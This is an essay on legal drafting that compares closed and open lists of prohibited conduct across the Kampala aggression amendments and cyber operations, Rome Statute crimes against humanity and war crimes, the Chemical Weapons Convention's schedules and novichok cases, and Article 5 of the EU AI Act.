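The 2021 report of the Permanent Mission of Liechtenstein to the United Nations examines cyber operations as aggression in detail. Liechtenstein and ten other governments organised three meetings of the report's fifteen legal advisers, the Council of Advisers, between October 2019 and January 2020. Ten of the advisers worked at American universities, and the rest included a Spanish prosecutor. Three technical experts assisted them, and the International Committee of the Red Cross and the prosecutor's office of the International Criminal Court each sent a representative. The convenor had founded the Global Institute for the Prevention of Aggression, which campaigns for the Kampala amendments, so the group was probably friendlier to prosecution than a panel of military lawyers would be.

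The advisers thought a cyber operation could fall within Article 8 bis in two ways. Judges could treat the list of acts as open, or they could read many of its items to include cyber operations, as long as they respected the Rome Statute's ban on extending crimes by analogy. The items that fitted most easily were (b) bombardment, (c) blockade, (d) attacks on another state's forces, (f) lending territory to an aggressor and (g) sending armed bands. The advisers did not see the word "armed" in the general definition as an obstacle, because the International Court of Justice had advised in its opinion on nuclear weapons that the rules on force apply "regardless of the weapons employed".

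The advisers disagreed more about the threshold. A few thought only an operation that killed or injured people could be a manifest violation of the UN Charter. Some would also have accepted large-scale physical destruction, and others were willing to consider an operation that only disabled important systems. They also disagreed on whether a series of small attacks could add up to a large one. One adviser suggested that an especially malicious motive could make up for an attack's lower intensity, but others thought this was inconsistent with the text.

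They agreed, however, that lowering the threshold for illegal force would be unwise. Under the UN Charter, a state that suffers an armed attack may use force to defend itself, and some governments, including that of the United States, treat any illegal use of force as an armed attack. If wiping a database counted as illegal force, such a government could claim a right to respond with missiles.

### A dam and a bank

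The report's introduction raises the question of what would follow if a state used ransomware (software that locks a computer system until somebody pays) to take control of a dam and opened its gates on the people downstream. The chapter on aggression does not return to this example, but a prosecutor could compare it with each of the listed acts. Suppose a military cyber unit opens the gates on the orders of its defence minister, and the flood drowns 400 people in the neighbouring country.

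Several items plainly do not apply. Nobody has blockaded a port, attacked the neighbour's forces or kept troops in another country after the agreement allowing them there ended. Item (f) concerns a third state that lets the aggressor use its territory, and a country whose servers carried the commands without its knowledge has not allowed that use. Item (g) could apply if the minister had hired a criminal gang, but the judges would have to decide whether hackers working remotely are an "armed band" that has been "sent". The advisers left that question open. Item (a) covers an attack by one state's armed forces on another's territory, which might include a remote attack, although the advisers did not list it among the items that fit most easily.

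The best candidate is the second half of (b), "the use of any weapons by a State against the territory of another State". The first half requires that the armed forces carry out the bombardment, but the second half requires only that a state use the weapons, so it would also cover hackers in an intelligence agency. Trahan (2022), in *Contributing to Cyber Peace by Maximizing the Potential for Deterrence*, stresses the word "any".

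The word "weapons" is harder to apply. The water killed people, the dam is a civilian structure, and the attackers used only code. The opinion on nuclear weapons helps less here than it might seem, because nobody doubts that a nuclear bomb is a weapon. The judges said that the type of weapon makes no difference, but not that anything harmful is a weapon. The minister's lawyers could also cite the District of Columbia ruling on the toilet bowl, since a dam, like a toilet bowl, is a fixed object.

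The prosecutor's better answer is that the weapon was the software, which somebody had written or adapted to open the gates. Judges would probably accept this. Otherwise a state could use software to cause damage that it may not cause with a bomb, and it is hard to believe that the drafters wanted that. But this argument relies on the drafters' purpose, and Article 22 limits how far a criminal court can rely on purpose when a word is ambiguous.

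After that, the threshold is easy to meet. The operation had no legal justification and killed 400 people, so its character and gravity both count against the minister. The advisers thought that "scale" could refer to the resources used, the planning involved or the extent of the consequences. An operation run by a dozen people at computers is small if scale means resources, but this one is very large if it means consequences. The prosecutor could leave the question of scale unresolved if two of the three components are enough, as most of the advisers believed.

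Proof might be a bigger obstacle than the definition. The prosecutor would have to trace the operation to a particular leader beyond reasonable doubt, and attackers try to prevent this. Trahan mentions Russian hackers who passed for Iranians by working through an Iranian spying operation to break into organisations in dozens of countries. The minister might also say that the unit was only supposed to lock the controls and that the gates opened by accident.

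The advisers considered a similar problem with NotPetya, destructive software aimed at Ukraine. It spread to more than 2,300 organisations in over 100 countries, according to *Securing justice for cyber-enabled international crimes* (Wilmshurst, Moynihan and van Benthem, 2026). The advisers thought the unexpected damage outside Ukraine could not be aggression, because those responsible had not intended it.

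Suppose the same unit leaves the dam alone and instead erases the records of the neighbour's largest banks, including the backups. People cannot prove what they own, and wages go unpaid for weeks, but nobody is hurt and every machine still works.

The advisers generally agreed that purely economic harm and interference in elections would not be manifest violations, and that attacks on financial infrastructure would not be either, depending on the consequences. Some wanted to give the question more thought. In the Lieber Institute's *Cyber Operations as Crimes at the International Criminal Court* (2023), Milena Sterio and Jennifer Trahan report that most experts agree, but Trahan was one of the advisers, so this support is not entirely independent. Trahan also notes the Dutch government's position that a catastrophic operation with very serious economic effects could amount to an armed attack.

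Opening the list would do little to help a prosecutor in the bank case. An unlisted act must still be "armed force" and pass the threshold, and erasing records probably meets neither requirement. In the dam case, whether the list is closed would matter only if the judges had first decided that code is not a weapon. So even for cyber operations, where the dispute over closure seemed most important, outcomes are likely to depend more often on the general definition and the threshold than on the list.

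The hardest cases are cyberattacks that stop systems working without breaking anything. If a cyber unit disabled all the weapons of another country's navy, Trahan would call it an attack on that country's forces under item (d), though it would still have to meet the threshold. A cyberattack that cuts power in midwinter is less clear. The Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley has argued to the prosecutor that one such Russian operation against Ukraine was grave enough for the court to take up, since a power cut reaches every home and hospital. That argument concerned the gravity requirement that applies to all the court's crimes. If patients died because a hospital lost power, judges would also have to decide how directly the deaths must follow from the operation, another question the advisers left open.

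If the two countries were already at war, the attack on the banks might instead be a war crime, but this also depends on the meaning of single words. The Rome Statute prohibits attacks on civilian "objects", and governments disagree on whether data can be an object. Wilmshurst and her co-authors list Denmark, Chile and Israel among those that think it cannot, and Austria, Germany and Norway among a growing number that think it can. A separate item prohibits destroying an enemy's "property" without military necessity. The ICC Office of the Prosecutor's *Draft Policy on Cyber-Enabled Crimes under the Rome Statute* (2025) took no position on "objects" but accepted that data could be "property". A prosecutor who fails to show that data is an "object" may therefore still be able to use the item on "property" elsewhere in the Statute's long list of war crimes.

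### The case that the list is out of date

Claxton (2021), in *A Critical Evaluation of the International Criminal Court's New Jurisdiction*, is much less hopeful, considering the list finite and probably outdated. Claxton counts cyberwarfare among its omissions, giving the example of sabotage that shuts down a country's electricity, transport or emergency services without anybody crossing its border. The thesis also quotes Sergey Sayapin, for whom the list "is exhaustive and must be interpreted restrictively".

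Some of this criticism is too strong. Claxton assumes that every listed act involves a physical intrusion into the victim's territory, but a navy can blockade a port from the open sea, and (d) covers an attack on a fleet anywhere. Claxton also regrets that election interference and false news fall outside the crime, but an open list would not cover them either, because they are not armed force.

The criticism is stronger on certainty. A leader who wants to know in advance whether an operation is criminal has to rely on academic opinion about what the word "weapons" covers. Claxton proposes that states rewrite the definition or that judges extend it by close analogy, but concedes that Article 22, strictly interpreted, bars judges from doing so.

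The prosecutor has nevertheless adopted the broader reading. On 3 December 2025 the office published its final policy on cyber-enabled crimes. The American Society of International Law describes the policy as the first major response by an international prosecuting authority to new technologies. Prosecutors will treat such cases "on an equal basis with other types of criminality" (quoted by GMA Network). The policy does not enlarge the court's jurisdiction, according to CADE's *International Criminal Court issues policy clarifying treatment of cyber-enabled crimes*, and it cannot bind the judges.

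In its draft of March 2025, the ICC Office of the Prosecutor took the view that an operation's effects determine whether it is a use of force, whatever technology a state uses. Hacking the navigation systems of warships and so causing deaths could be an act of aggression, but an operation with no physical consequences would be "less straightforward". Singapore's NUS Centre for International Law compared the draft with the positions that states had taken at the United Nations and advised more care in asserting a customary rule where states still disagree.

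The prosecutor does not expect a purely digital war of aggression any time soon. According to the final policy, as Wilmshurst and colleagues quote it, cyber operations are more likely to form part of a wider campaign that also uses physical force. Prosecutors would then judge the character, gravity and scale of the whole campaign. In the bank example, if the minister's troops invaded on the day the records disappeared, the loss of the records would count towards the gravity of the invasion, even though it could not support a charge alone.

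So far this is only a prosecutor's opinion. Just Security's *Securing Justice for Cyber-Enabled International Crimes* notes that the court's investigation in Ukraine reportedly covers cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, but the court cannot try Russia's leaders for aggression. Counting regional statements, more than 100 states have taken a public position on how international law applies to cyber operations, but only Austria's mentions international criminal law.

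### Other inhumane acts

One argument for letting judges add to the aggression list comes from Robert Heinsch, whose work Claxton discusses. Heinsch concedes that a strict principle of legality would require a closed list, but replies that international law applies the principle less strictly than national law does. He cites the residual clause in Article 7, on crimes against humanity. Article 8 bis has no such clause, so Article 7 is weak support for adding to the aggression list, though it does show what happens when drafters include a residual clause explicitly.

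Article 7 names ten kinds of act, from murder and enslavement to persecution and apartheid. Item (k) adds "other inhumane acts of a similar character" that intentionally cause great suffering, or serious injury to the body or to mental or physical health. The court's Elements of Crimes define "character" as the nature and gravity of the act, so judges must compare the act with the ten named kinds. They must also find that the victims suffered serious harm. Like the named acts, the act must be part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians.

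These limits have excluded some conduct. In 2012, judges decided which charges could go to trial against three Kenyans, including the politician Uhuru Kenyatta, over the violence that followed Kenya's 2007 election. They held that item (k) had to be read conservatively and that prosecutors could not use it for conduct that one of the named acts already covered. They accepted forcible circumcision as an inhumane act, but not the destruction of homes and businesses. The prosecutor later dropped the cases, so the ruling was never tested at trial.

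By the same reasoning, item (k) would probably not cover the attack on the banks unless the prosecutor could show serious injury to people's health. Trahan excludes election interference because it does not cause great suffering. In a closer case, suggested by the prosecutor's draft policy, somebody who steals and publishes people's most intimate medical records, such as notes from psychological treatment, might well commit an inhumane act. No named item clearly covers such a leak, and it could certainly harm a victim's mental health, but it is much more doubtful that it is similar in nature to murder or torture.

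### The conviction of Dominic Ongwen

The court tested item (k) most fully in the case of Dominic Ongwen, a commander in the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group in northern Uganda that had abducted him as a child. The group also abducted women and girls, and its commanders distributed them to fighters as "wives". The women had to have sex with the men assigned to them, keep house and bear children, and they risked beatings or death if they tried to leave. The charges against Ongwen covered the period from July 2002 to December 2005.

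Most of this was already criminal under the named items, which include rape, sexual slavery, enslavement, torture and forced pregnancy. The prosecutor charged all of these and added forced marriage as an "other inhumane act". The defence objected in 2016, before the trial began, that the Rome Statute contained no such crime and that sexual slavery already covered the conduct.

In February 2021 the trial judges convicted Ongwen on 61 counts, two of them for forced marriage. They found that the named crimes did not fully capture the wrong done to victims of forced marriage. Sexual slavery concerns control over a person and her sexual life, while forced marriage imposes the duties and status of a wife, including an exclusive bond with one man. The stigma can outlast a woman's captivity, as her neighbours may still regard her as a rebel's wife and her children as a rebel's children.

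On appeal, the defence argued that punishing Ongwen for an offence the Statute did not name violated the principle of legality. The appeal judges rejected this in December 2022 and upheld all the convictions. They reasoned that Ongwen's crime was "other inhumane acts", which the Statute had defined before he acted, and that forced marriage was the way he had committed it. The drafters had deliberately left the category open because they could not foresee every inhumane act. The judges also upheld separate convictions for sexual slavery and forced marriage, since each crime required something the other did not.

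This answer is sound, but a court could give it about any residual clause, however vague. The test that the European Court of Human Rights applied to the supermarket manager in *Cantoni* would require that Ongwen could have foreseen the risk of liability. Earlier rulings would have done little to help him foresee it. In 2007, trial judges at the Special Court for Sierra Leone, which tried crimes from that country's civil war, thought that sexual slavery already covered forced marriage. That court's appeal judges disagreed in 2008 and recognised forced marriage as a distinct inhumane act, but this was more than two years after the end of the period for which Ongwen stood trial.

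Yet it seems hard to argue that Ongwen was treated unfairly. A commander who hands abducted girls to his fighters knows that he is doing something criminal, whatever lawyers later call it. He would also have gone to prison without item (k), because the other 59 convictions did not depend on it. The clause let the court recognize a harm that the named crimes described incompletely, and that recognition may matter a good deal to the women who suffered it.

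For the same reason, the case was an easy test of legality. A prosecution for leaking medical records would be a harder test, since the defendant might have committed no other international crime and could more fairly claim that he had no warning.

### Adding to the war crimes list

The Rome Statute uses a third technique for war crimes. Article 8 contained fifty offences in 1998, and most of them appear under headings that end with "namely, any of the following acts". This wording closes the list much more clearly than anything in Article 8 bis. If judges encounter a harmful method of warfare that no item covers, they must leave it to the member states to add one.

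The member states did so in December 2017, when they added three kinds of weapon for both international and civil wars: biological weapons, weapons that injure mainly by fragments invisible to X-rays, and lasers designed to blind people permanently. In 2019 they extended the crime of starving civilians from international wars to civil wars.

An amendment gives clear warning because the new item is written down and applies only to later acts. But the process is slow. States banned blinding lasers by a separate treaty in 1995, and criminal liability at the court followed only 22 years later. Biological weapons were also known in 1998, but the drafters left out an express ban because they could not agree on whether to ban nuclear weapons too.

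The amendments also apply unevenly, because under Article 121 of the Statute a change to the list of crimes takes effect only for the member states that accept it. If a member state has not accepted the change, the court cannot try its nationals for the new crime, or anyone who commits the crime on its territory. For example, the court cannot try a soldier from such a state for blinding people with a laser, even if the victims' own state has accepted the amendment. By March 2025, 12 of the court's 125 member states had ratified the amendment on starvation, according to the ICC Office of the Prosecutor.

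This technique can fail completely, as one item in Article 8 shows. The item prohibits weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, but only if an annex to the Statute names them. The prosecutor's draft noted that states had not yet added any weapon to the annex, so nobody can be convicted under the general standard, even though it has been in the treaty since 1998.

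The contrast between forced marriage and cyberattack cannot show which kind of list works better. The court has upheld a conviction for forced marriage under a residual clause, rejecting a challenge based on legality, but it has never had to decide whether the aggression list covers a cyberattack. Much of that difference is due to jurisdiction, since the ordinary rules let the prosecutor bring Ongwen to trial, while the special rules on aggression keep most cases out of the court. The judges in a first cyber case might well accept that code is a weapon, in which case the Kampala list would cover the attack without a residual clause.

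## The Chemical Weapons Convention: a general ban with lists for inspection

The Rome Statute makes one of its weapons bans depend on an annex that is still empty. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997 and has 193 member states, also has an annex, which lists chemicals to determine what governments must routinely report and open to inspection. Its ban depends instead on a general test of which chemicals are weapons.

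### A test of purpose

Article II, in the text published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Convention, defines a toxic chemical as any chemical whose action on life processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. Every such chemical is a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose. This exemption holds only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". The same test, which lawyers call the general purpose criterion, applies to the ingredients for making toxic chemicals.

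The permitted purposes are peaceful activities such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against toxic chemicals; military uses that do not rely on toxicity, such as rocket fuel; and law enforcement, including riot control. Because the ban lists what is allowed, it still covers any harmful purpose that the convention's drafters forgot, whereas an act that the Kampala drafters forgot may not be a crime. The convention also permits "other peaceful purposes", a residual clause that narrows the ban to protect industry if the drafters left out a legitimate use.

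The annex has three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 lists the most toxic chemicals known from past weapons programmes, such as sarin, and the ingredients used in the final step of making them. Schedules 2 and 3 cover chemicals with more civilian uses. Phosgene, for example, was a poison gas in the First World War and is now a raw material for plastics. Article II states that the schedules exist for verification. A government may make a small, declared amount of sarin to test gas masks, but it breaches the Convention if it kills somebody with an unlisted chemical.

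Chlorine, which is on none of the schedules, shows why the drafters did not simply ban a list of chemicals. Waterworks use it to disinfect drinking water, and factories use it to make PVC. In April 1915 German troops released it from cylinders near Ypres and killed large numbers of soldiers. If the ban were a closed list, including chlorine would prohibit these civilian uses, while omitting it would permit attacks like the one at Ypres. A limit on quantity would not help much, because a big waterworks may store more than an attacker needs.

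Under the general purpose criterion, a cylinder of chlorine is lawful when it is meant for treating water but is a chemical weapon when it is meant to be dropped on a town. OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force dropped chlorine from a helicopter on Douma in 2018, killing 43 people. Syria had joined the Convention in 2013, and inspectors had verified the destruction of its declared stockpile by 2014 (Koblentz 2026, *Chemical Security Is National Security*). They could not realistically have destroyed the country's chlorine too, because it has lawful uses.

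### Novichok

The schedules remained unchanged for more than twenty years. During that time, publications alleged that the Soviet Union had developed novichoks, a group of nerve agents more toxic than those in Schedule 1. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) reports that the OPCW's scientific advisers considered the subject in 2011 but could not verify the claims. Published accounts disagreed on the agents' chemical structures.

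On 4 March 2018 a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. OPCW inspectors took their own samples, and independent laboratories confirmed the chemical that Britain had identified. That June, in nearby Amesbury, Dawn Sturgess sprayed her wrists from a discarded perfume bottle containing the same agent. She fell ill within fifteen minutes (Costanzi and Koblentz, *Updating the CWC*, 2020) and later died.

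The OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) confirms that the chemical was "unscheduled". It was still illegal, because it was toxic and poisoning a former spy is not a permitted purpose. Within days, Britain told the OPCW's Executive Council that Russia was probably implicated in chemical weapons use, without waiting for an amendment to the list. Russia denied involvement, and the dispute was about who had carried out the poisoning. If the Convention had banned only scheduled chemicals, Russia could also have argued that nobody had breached it.

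The amendment followed a fixed procedure. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed two new families of chemicals in October 2018, and Russia proposed five additions the next month. The Executive Council recommended the first proposal and rejected Russia's, largely because one of the five did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. Russia and Burundi objected, which sent both proposals to a conference of all member states. Russia withdrew the disputed item, and on 27 November 2019 the conference adopted the rest of both proposals by consensus.

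The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, 27 months after the attack in Salisbury. They applied to every member at once because changes of this kind need no ratification, as the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019) explains. Amendments to the Rome Statute's list of war crimes, by contrast, apply only to the states that accept them. Governments may find automatic updates easier to accept when the list determines what they must report and the underlying ban stays the same.

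Some accounts did not make this distinction. Although Novichok weapons were already illegal, Chemistry World's *Chemical weapons watchdog to add Novichok agents to list* described the decision as the first time that any class of chemical "has been prohibited" since the Convention took effect.

The two proposals also differed in how wide an entry should be. Each American, Canadian and Dutch family fixed the core of a molecule and let four attached groups vary. Kelle counts 880 possible forms for each of two of these groups and 386,760 combinations for the other two, leaving out forms that contain rings. That gives

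880 × 880 × 386,760 ≈ 300 billion molecules.

Russia objected that some of the chemicals in the wide entries might not be very toxic. Its own versions of the two families covered seven molecules in total. The wide entries risked covering too much and the narrow ones too little, but covering too much is less of a problem in a schedule than in a ban, because listing a harmless chemical creates paperwork but doesn't classify it as a weapon.

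In August 2020, about ten weeks after the amendment took effect, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with another novichok that even the broad entries did not cover. It combined features of two new entries but matched neither, and it was not on any schedule. Kelle concludes that no list, "no matter how long and sophisticated, will ever be complete".

### What the gap cost

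The OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) lists the duties that took effect on 7 June 2020 for newly listed chemicals. A government that worked with these chemicals, for instance to develop antidotes, had to declare the site, describe it in detail and report each year on past and planned activity. It also had to give notice before sending the chemicals to another member state. Inspectors would visit newly declared sites and could record undeclared work as an open issue.

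These rules did not apply retrospectively. A laboratory already doing such work had until 2 October 2020 to declare itself, and the first report on past activity covered only the period from 7 June. A laboratory that had studied the newly listed agents for years and stopped that spring would have had nothing to report about them. A broad entry in Schedule 2 already covered a few chemicals related to the new agents, but not the one used in Salisbury.

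The gap also left investigators less prepared. In 2018 the OPCW's scientific advisers found no reliable published data on the agents' toxicity, how to detect them or how to treat victims. After the amendment, the OPCW added reference data for some of the new chemicals to the database its laboratories use. But secrecy had caused part of this problem, and some governments feared that sharing information would help others make the agents.

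Earlier listing would probably not have prevented the Salisbury attack. A government that hides a weapons programme will not declare it just because its product has been added to a schedule. The Convention already required members to declare all their chemical weapons, scheduled or not, and Britain accused Russia of breaking that duty. The ban also covers factories for unscheduled weapons chemicals that have no permitted use above one tonne a year, although the definition of such a factory excludes plants able to make less than a tonne. Earlier listing would have given inspectors more information about open, lawful research, and so made hidden work somewhat easier to recognise.

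### Proving purpose

Kelle asks how an official is supposed to know whether somebody intends a chemical as a weapon. A chemist can identify a molecule and compare it with a schedule, though even that is impractical for many customs officers. An official has to infer purpose from the circumstances.

Suppose inspectors find five kilograms of an unscheduled nerve agent in a military laboratory, and the director says it is for testing gas masks. Protection is a permitted purpose and the type of chemical fits it, but such tests might need only a few grams. The excess suggests that the explanation is false or incomplete, and the inspectors can ask for test records and compare them with the stock. Because the convention refers to "types and quantities", they do not have to determine the director's private intentions.

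But the Convention sets no figure for this case. It allows each country at most one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total for permitted purposes, and leaves the amount of an unscheduled chemical to judgement. In 2023, 26 years after the Convention took effect, *The CWC Schedules* (Costanzi, Crowley and Dando) asked the member states to set up a group to write guidelines on types and quantities. Hart's arrangement, in which an agency spells out a vague duty before anybody is punished, would have provided such guidelines much earlier.

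The permitted purposes can be vague too. In October 2002 Russian forces pumped a drug related to fentanyl, a powerful anaesthetic, into a Moscow theatre where gunmen were holding hostages, and more than 120 hostages died. Russia could describe this as law enforcement, which the convention permits. Almost two decades later the member states decided that spraying drugs that act on the central nervous system was inconsistent with law enforcement. This decision clarified the standard, but the schedules still listed only one chemical of this kind, as Costanzi and colleagues note.

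In an assassination, the purpose is obvious, but it is hard to find out who was responsible. Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024. Two years later, the *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (Government of Sweden, 2026) reported that samples from his body contained epibatidine, a toxin found in South American frogs, and called this a Russian breach of the Convention. Epibatidine is not on the Convention's schedules, which list only two toxins, ricin and saxitoxin.

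Russia's representative replied that toxins belong only under a separate treaty on biological and toxin weapons. That treaty has no inspectorate, and formal complaints under it go to the Security Council, where Russia has a veto. The reply is weak because Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention covers chemicals "regardless of their origin". The Lieber Institute's *The Alleged Poisoning of Alexei Navalny* (2026) likewise concludes that epibatidine falls under both treaties.

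Enforcement has been much weaker than the definition, for reasons that a longer schedule would not have fixed. A member can demand an inspection on another's territory, but Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny* reports that no state has ever used this power. Marc-Michael Blum, a former OPCW official, told Meduza that inspectors would probably find nothing, since an ordinary laboratory could have made the epibatidine and removed the traces. The OPCW confirmed the use of nerve agents in 2018 and 2020 but did not formally find Russia in breach. Inspection also depends on money, and Koblentz wrote in October 2026 that the United States had halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

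Wide definitions carry a different risk when a national court applies them to individuals. Congress copied the Convention's definition into American criminal law, and prosecutors used it against Carol Anne Bond, who had spread irritant chemicals on the car, mailbox and doorknob of a woman who was pregnant by Bond's husband. The woman suffered a minor burn on her thumb. In 2014 the Supreme Court held that the statute did not cover this attack. It would not assume that Congress had meant to treat local assaults as chemical weapons crimes, and noted that on the government's reading a parent could commit one by poisoning goldfish with vinegar. The result seems sensible, but Bond could not have predicted it from the wording of the law.

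### Purpose and quantity in AI

Many AI products, like chlorine, can be used to help or to harm. A clinic might use voice-cloning software to recreate the voice of a patient who is losing the ability to speak, while a fraudster might use the same software to imitate the patient and ask his mother for money. Banning voice cloning would stop the clinic too, but leaving it off a closed list of prohibited uses would leave the fraud to other laws. A purpose test would allow the clinic's use and prohibit the fraudster's, even if nobody had foreseen the software when the test was written.

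Quantity could sometimes provide evidence here too. If the clinic has forty patients but its account generates 200,000 telephone calls a night, an investigator has good reason to doubt the stated purpose. But the investigator needs honest records to make that comparison. An OPCW laboratory can identify a nerve agent in a blood sample even if the poisoner has destroyed every document. By contrast, a recording may show that a voice is artificial without showing which copy of the software made it, or for whom. Software can also be copied without warehouse space or ingredients that a supplier could report.

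The test is even harder to apply to general-purpose models. A company may intend its model for teaching, programming and thousands of other lawful tasks, while a few customers use it for fraud. Chlorine producers also serve many kinds of customer, but each cylinder ends up with one holder, whose purpose an inspector can examine, whereas a single model can serve millions of people at once. The test would have to apply to each use separately, because calling the whole model a weapon due to its worst user would be like closing the chlorine industry because of the attack at Douma.

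This is not always a disadvantage for the enforcer. A company that runs the model on its own computers can record what customers request, whereas a chlorine producer seldom sees what happens to a cylinder after delivery. But searching those records would intrude on customers' privacy, and the company has no record of what people do with a model they download and run themselves.

Proposals to apply the general purpose criterion itself to AI are hard to find. Writers who take the Convention as a model tend to borrow its institutions instead. For example, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests a global register of computing hardware, quotas for chip production and compulsory declarations of data centres, under a body similar to the OPCW. These measures rely on chips being physical and countable, as chemicals are. They would reveal much less about purpose, because the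 same data centre can train a model to design medicines or to run scams, whereas a stock of five kilograms of nerve agent is suspicious in itself.

Sceptics doubt that arms control can work for a technology as versatile as AI. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) compare AI to electricity and list its general usefulness as one reason it is hard to control. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) considers a ban on all military uses of AI probably infeasible, and the Centre for Future Generations questions whether existing agreements on chemical and biological weapons could assess what advanced AI can do. Project Ploughshares' *The dilemma of dual-use AI* acknowledges that the Chemical Weapons Convention has had to address the misuse of household items, but considers AI a distinct problem because it can be added so easily to both civilian and military technology.

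These objections are strong against a ban on the technology but weaker against a ban on certain purposes, which would leave AI itself lawful, just as the Convention leaves chlorine lawful. They remain serious for inspection, because an inspector who understands what a model can do may still not know what its users intend.

An AI law could nonetheless copy the Convention's structure. It could prohibit, for example, any use of AI intended to defraud people, and separately list the kinds of system whose operators must register and keep records. If somebody invented a new kind of system, its operators would not have to register until the legislature extended the list, but using it for fraud would already be illegal. During the delay discussed earlier, officials would lack the operators' records and would have to prove a fraudster's purpose some other way.

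## Article 5 of the EU AI Act: a list of prohibited practices

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, a regulation that came into force in August 2024, prohibits a list of named AI practices. The original eight prohibitions took effect on 2 February 2025. The Act has no general ban to supplement the list, so a practice that is not named is lawful under Article 5. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, bans a poison whether or not its schedules name it.

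The Act places "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants, in a tier below the prohibited practices. These uses are lawful if the provider, which puts the system on the market, and the deployer, which uses it, meet requirements such as risk management and human oversight. Some other systems are subject only to disclosure duties, and most are not subject even to those.

### The eight practices

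Article 5, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, letters its prohibitions from (a) to (h). In plain words, they cover the use of AI for:

- (a) manipulating or deceiving people, or influencing them without their awareness, so that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made and somebody suffers, or is reasonably likely to suffer, "significant harm";
- (b) exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour, with the same kind of harm;
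- (c) scoring people over a period of time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment that is "unjustified or disproportionate" to their behaviour;
- (d) predicting whether a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or from personality traits;
- (e) building or enlarging a face recognition database by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras;
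- (f) inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- (g) sorting individuals by biometric data, such as their faces, to infer their race, religion or philosophy, politics, union membership, sexual orientation or sex life;
- (h) identifying people remotely and in real time in public places for law enforcement, typically by face recognition, with three exceptions.

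Items (a) to (g) prohibit selling the AI systems they describe as well as using them. Item (h) prohibits only use, so a company does not breach Article 5 by selling live face recognition to the police.

The exceptions to (h) are also a closed list. Police may use live identification to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use it to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find a suspect in a crime listed in an annex, if that crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. A judge or independent authority must approve each use beforehand. In an emergency, police can start first and apply within 24 hours, but they must stop and delete the data if approval is refused. Police cannot use any of these exceptions until their country has passed a law allowing it.

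### Who can change the list

Article 5 is much more clearly a complete list than the seven acts in the Kampala definition, whose completeness lawyers still debate. It begins "The following AI practices shall be prohibited" and has neither a residual clause nor a general definition that the items could illustrate. The Act's preamble describes the practices as particularly harmful and contrary to EU values, which explains the prohibitions but does not add to them. An unlisted practice may still break other EU laws, such as the data protection rules, because Article 5 does not affect those laws.

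*Article 112*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires the Commission, the EU's executive body, to assess once a year whether the list needs amendment. The Commission must send its findings to the European Parliament and to the Council, where the member states' governments sit.

The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) confirms that, even after the assessment, only new legislation can amend Article 5. The European Parliament and the Council must therefore both agree to any change. They have amended the article once, through their *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which added two prohibitions on AI-generated sexual imagery. These took effect on 2 December 2026, as Stanciuc reported in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026).

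The list of high-risk uses, Annex III, is easier to change than Article 5. The Commission can add, alter or delete entries itself through a delegated act, a kind of regulation that the legislature has authorised it to make. A new entry must fall within one of the annex's eight areas, such as employment or border control, and must pose a risk at least equal to that of the uses already listed. Judges make a similar comparison when they apply a residual clause, but only after somebody has acted, whereas a delegated act gives people notice beforehand.

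The Chemical Weapons Convention's ban is general, so it rarely needs changing, and its schedules are fairly easy to update. The AI Act combines a closed list of prohibited practices with a slow amendment process, so a harmful new practice can stay outside Article 5 until the legislature acts.

Even the yearly review has been slow. The Commission delivered the first one in May 2026, almost 22 months after the Act came into force. It had consulted governments on the prohibitions in May 2025 and the public that June and July, so by the time of delivery much of the evidence was about a year old. Most of the governments present in May 2025 saw no need to change the prohibitions, which had applied for little more than three months.

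The Commission looks for practices missing from the list that undermine EU values or fundamental rights and that other EU laws do not adequately address. One government suggested banning the use of AI to develop malware that could damage critical infrastructure. The Commission thought laws on cybersecurity and hacking already covered the danger, but kept the idea for further monitoring.

### Standards inside the list

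An item on a closed list can still be vague. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) divide item (a) into four conditions. Somebody must sell or use an AI system, and the system must use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. That behaviour must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

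The Act does not define "significant harm". The Commission suggests considering how severe the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are, whether it accumulates, and whether it can be undone. Death or serious injury qualifies, while a bruise normally does not. The Commission takes these factors by analogy from other EU law, including a judgment on cockle fishing in the Dutch Wadden Sea, which probably gives chatbot companies little guidance.

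Suppose a fraudster uses cloned voices to trick 10,000 people into sending €40 each. The total is €400,000, but no victim has lost much. Under the guidelines, the number of people affected counts towards significance, but the effect on individuals must also be significant in each case. The fraud is a crime, but it is hard to say whether it also breaches Article 5. In its 2026 review, the European Commission said it would watch how member states interpret significant financial harm.

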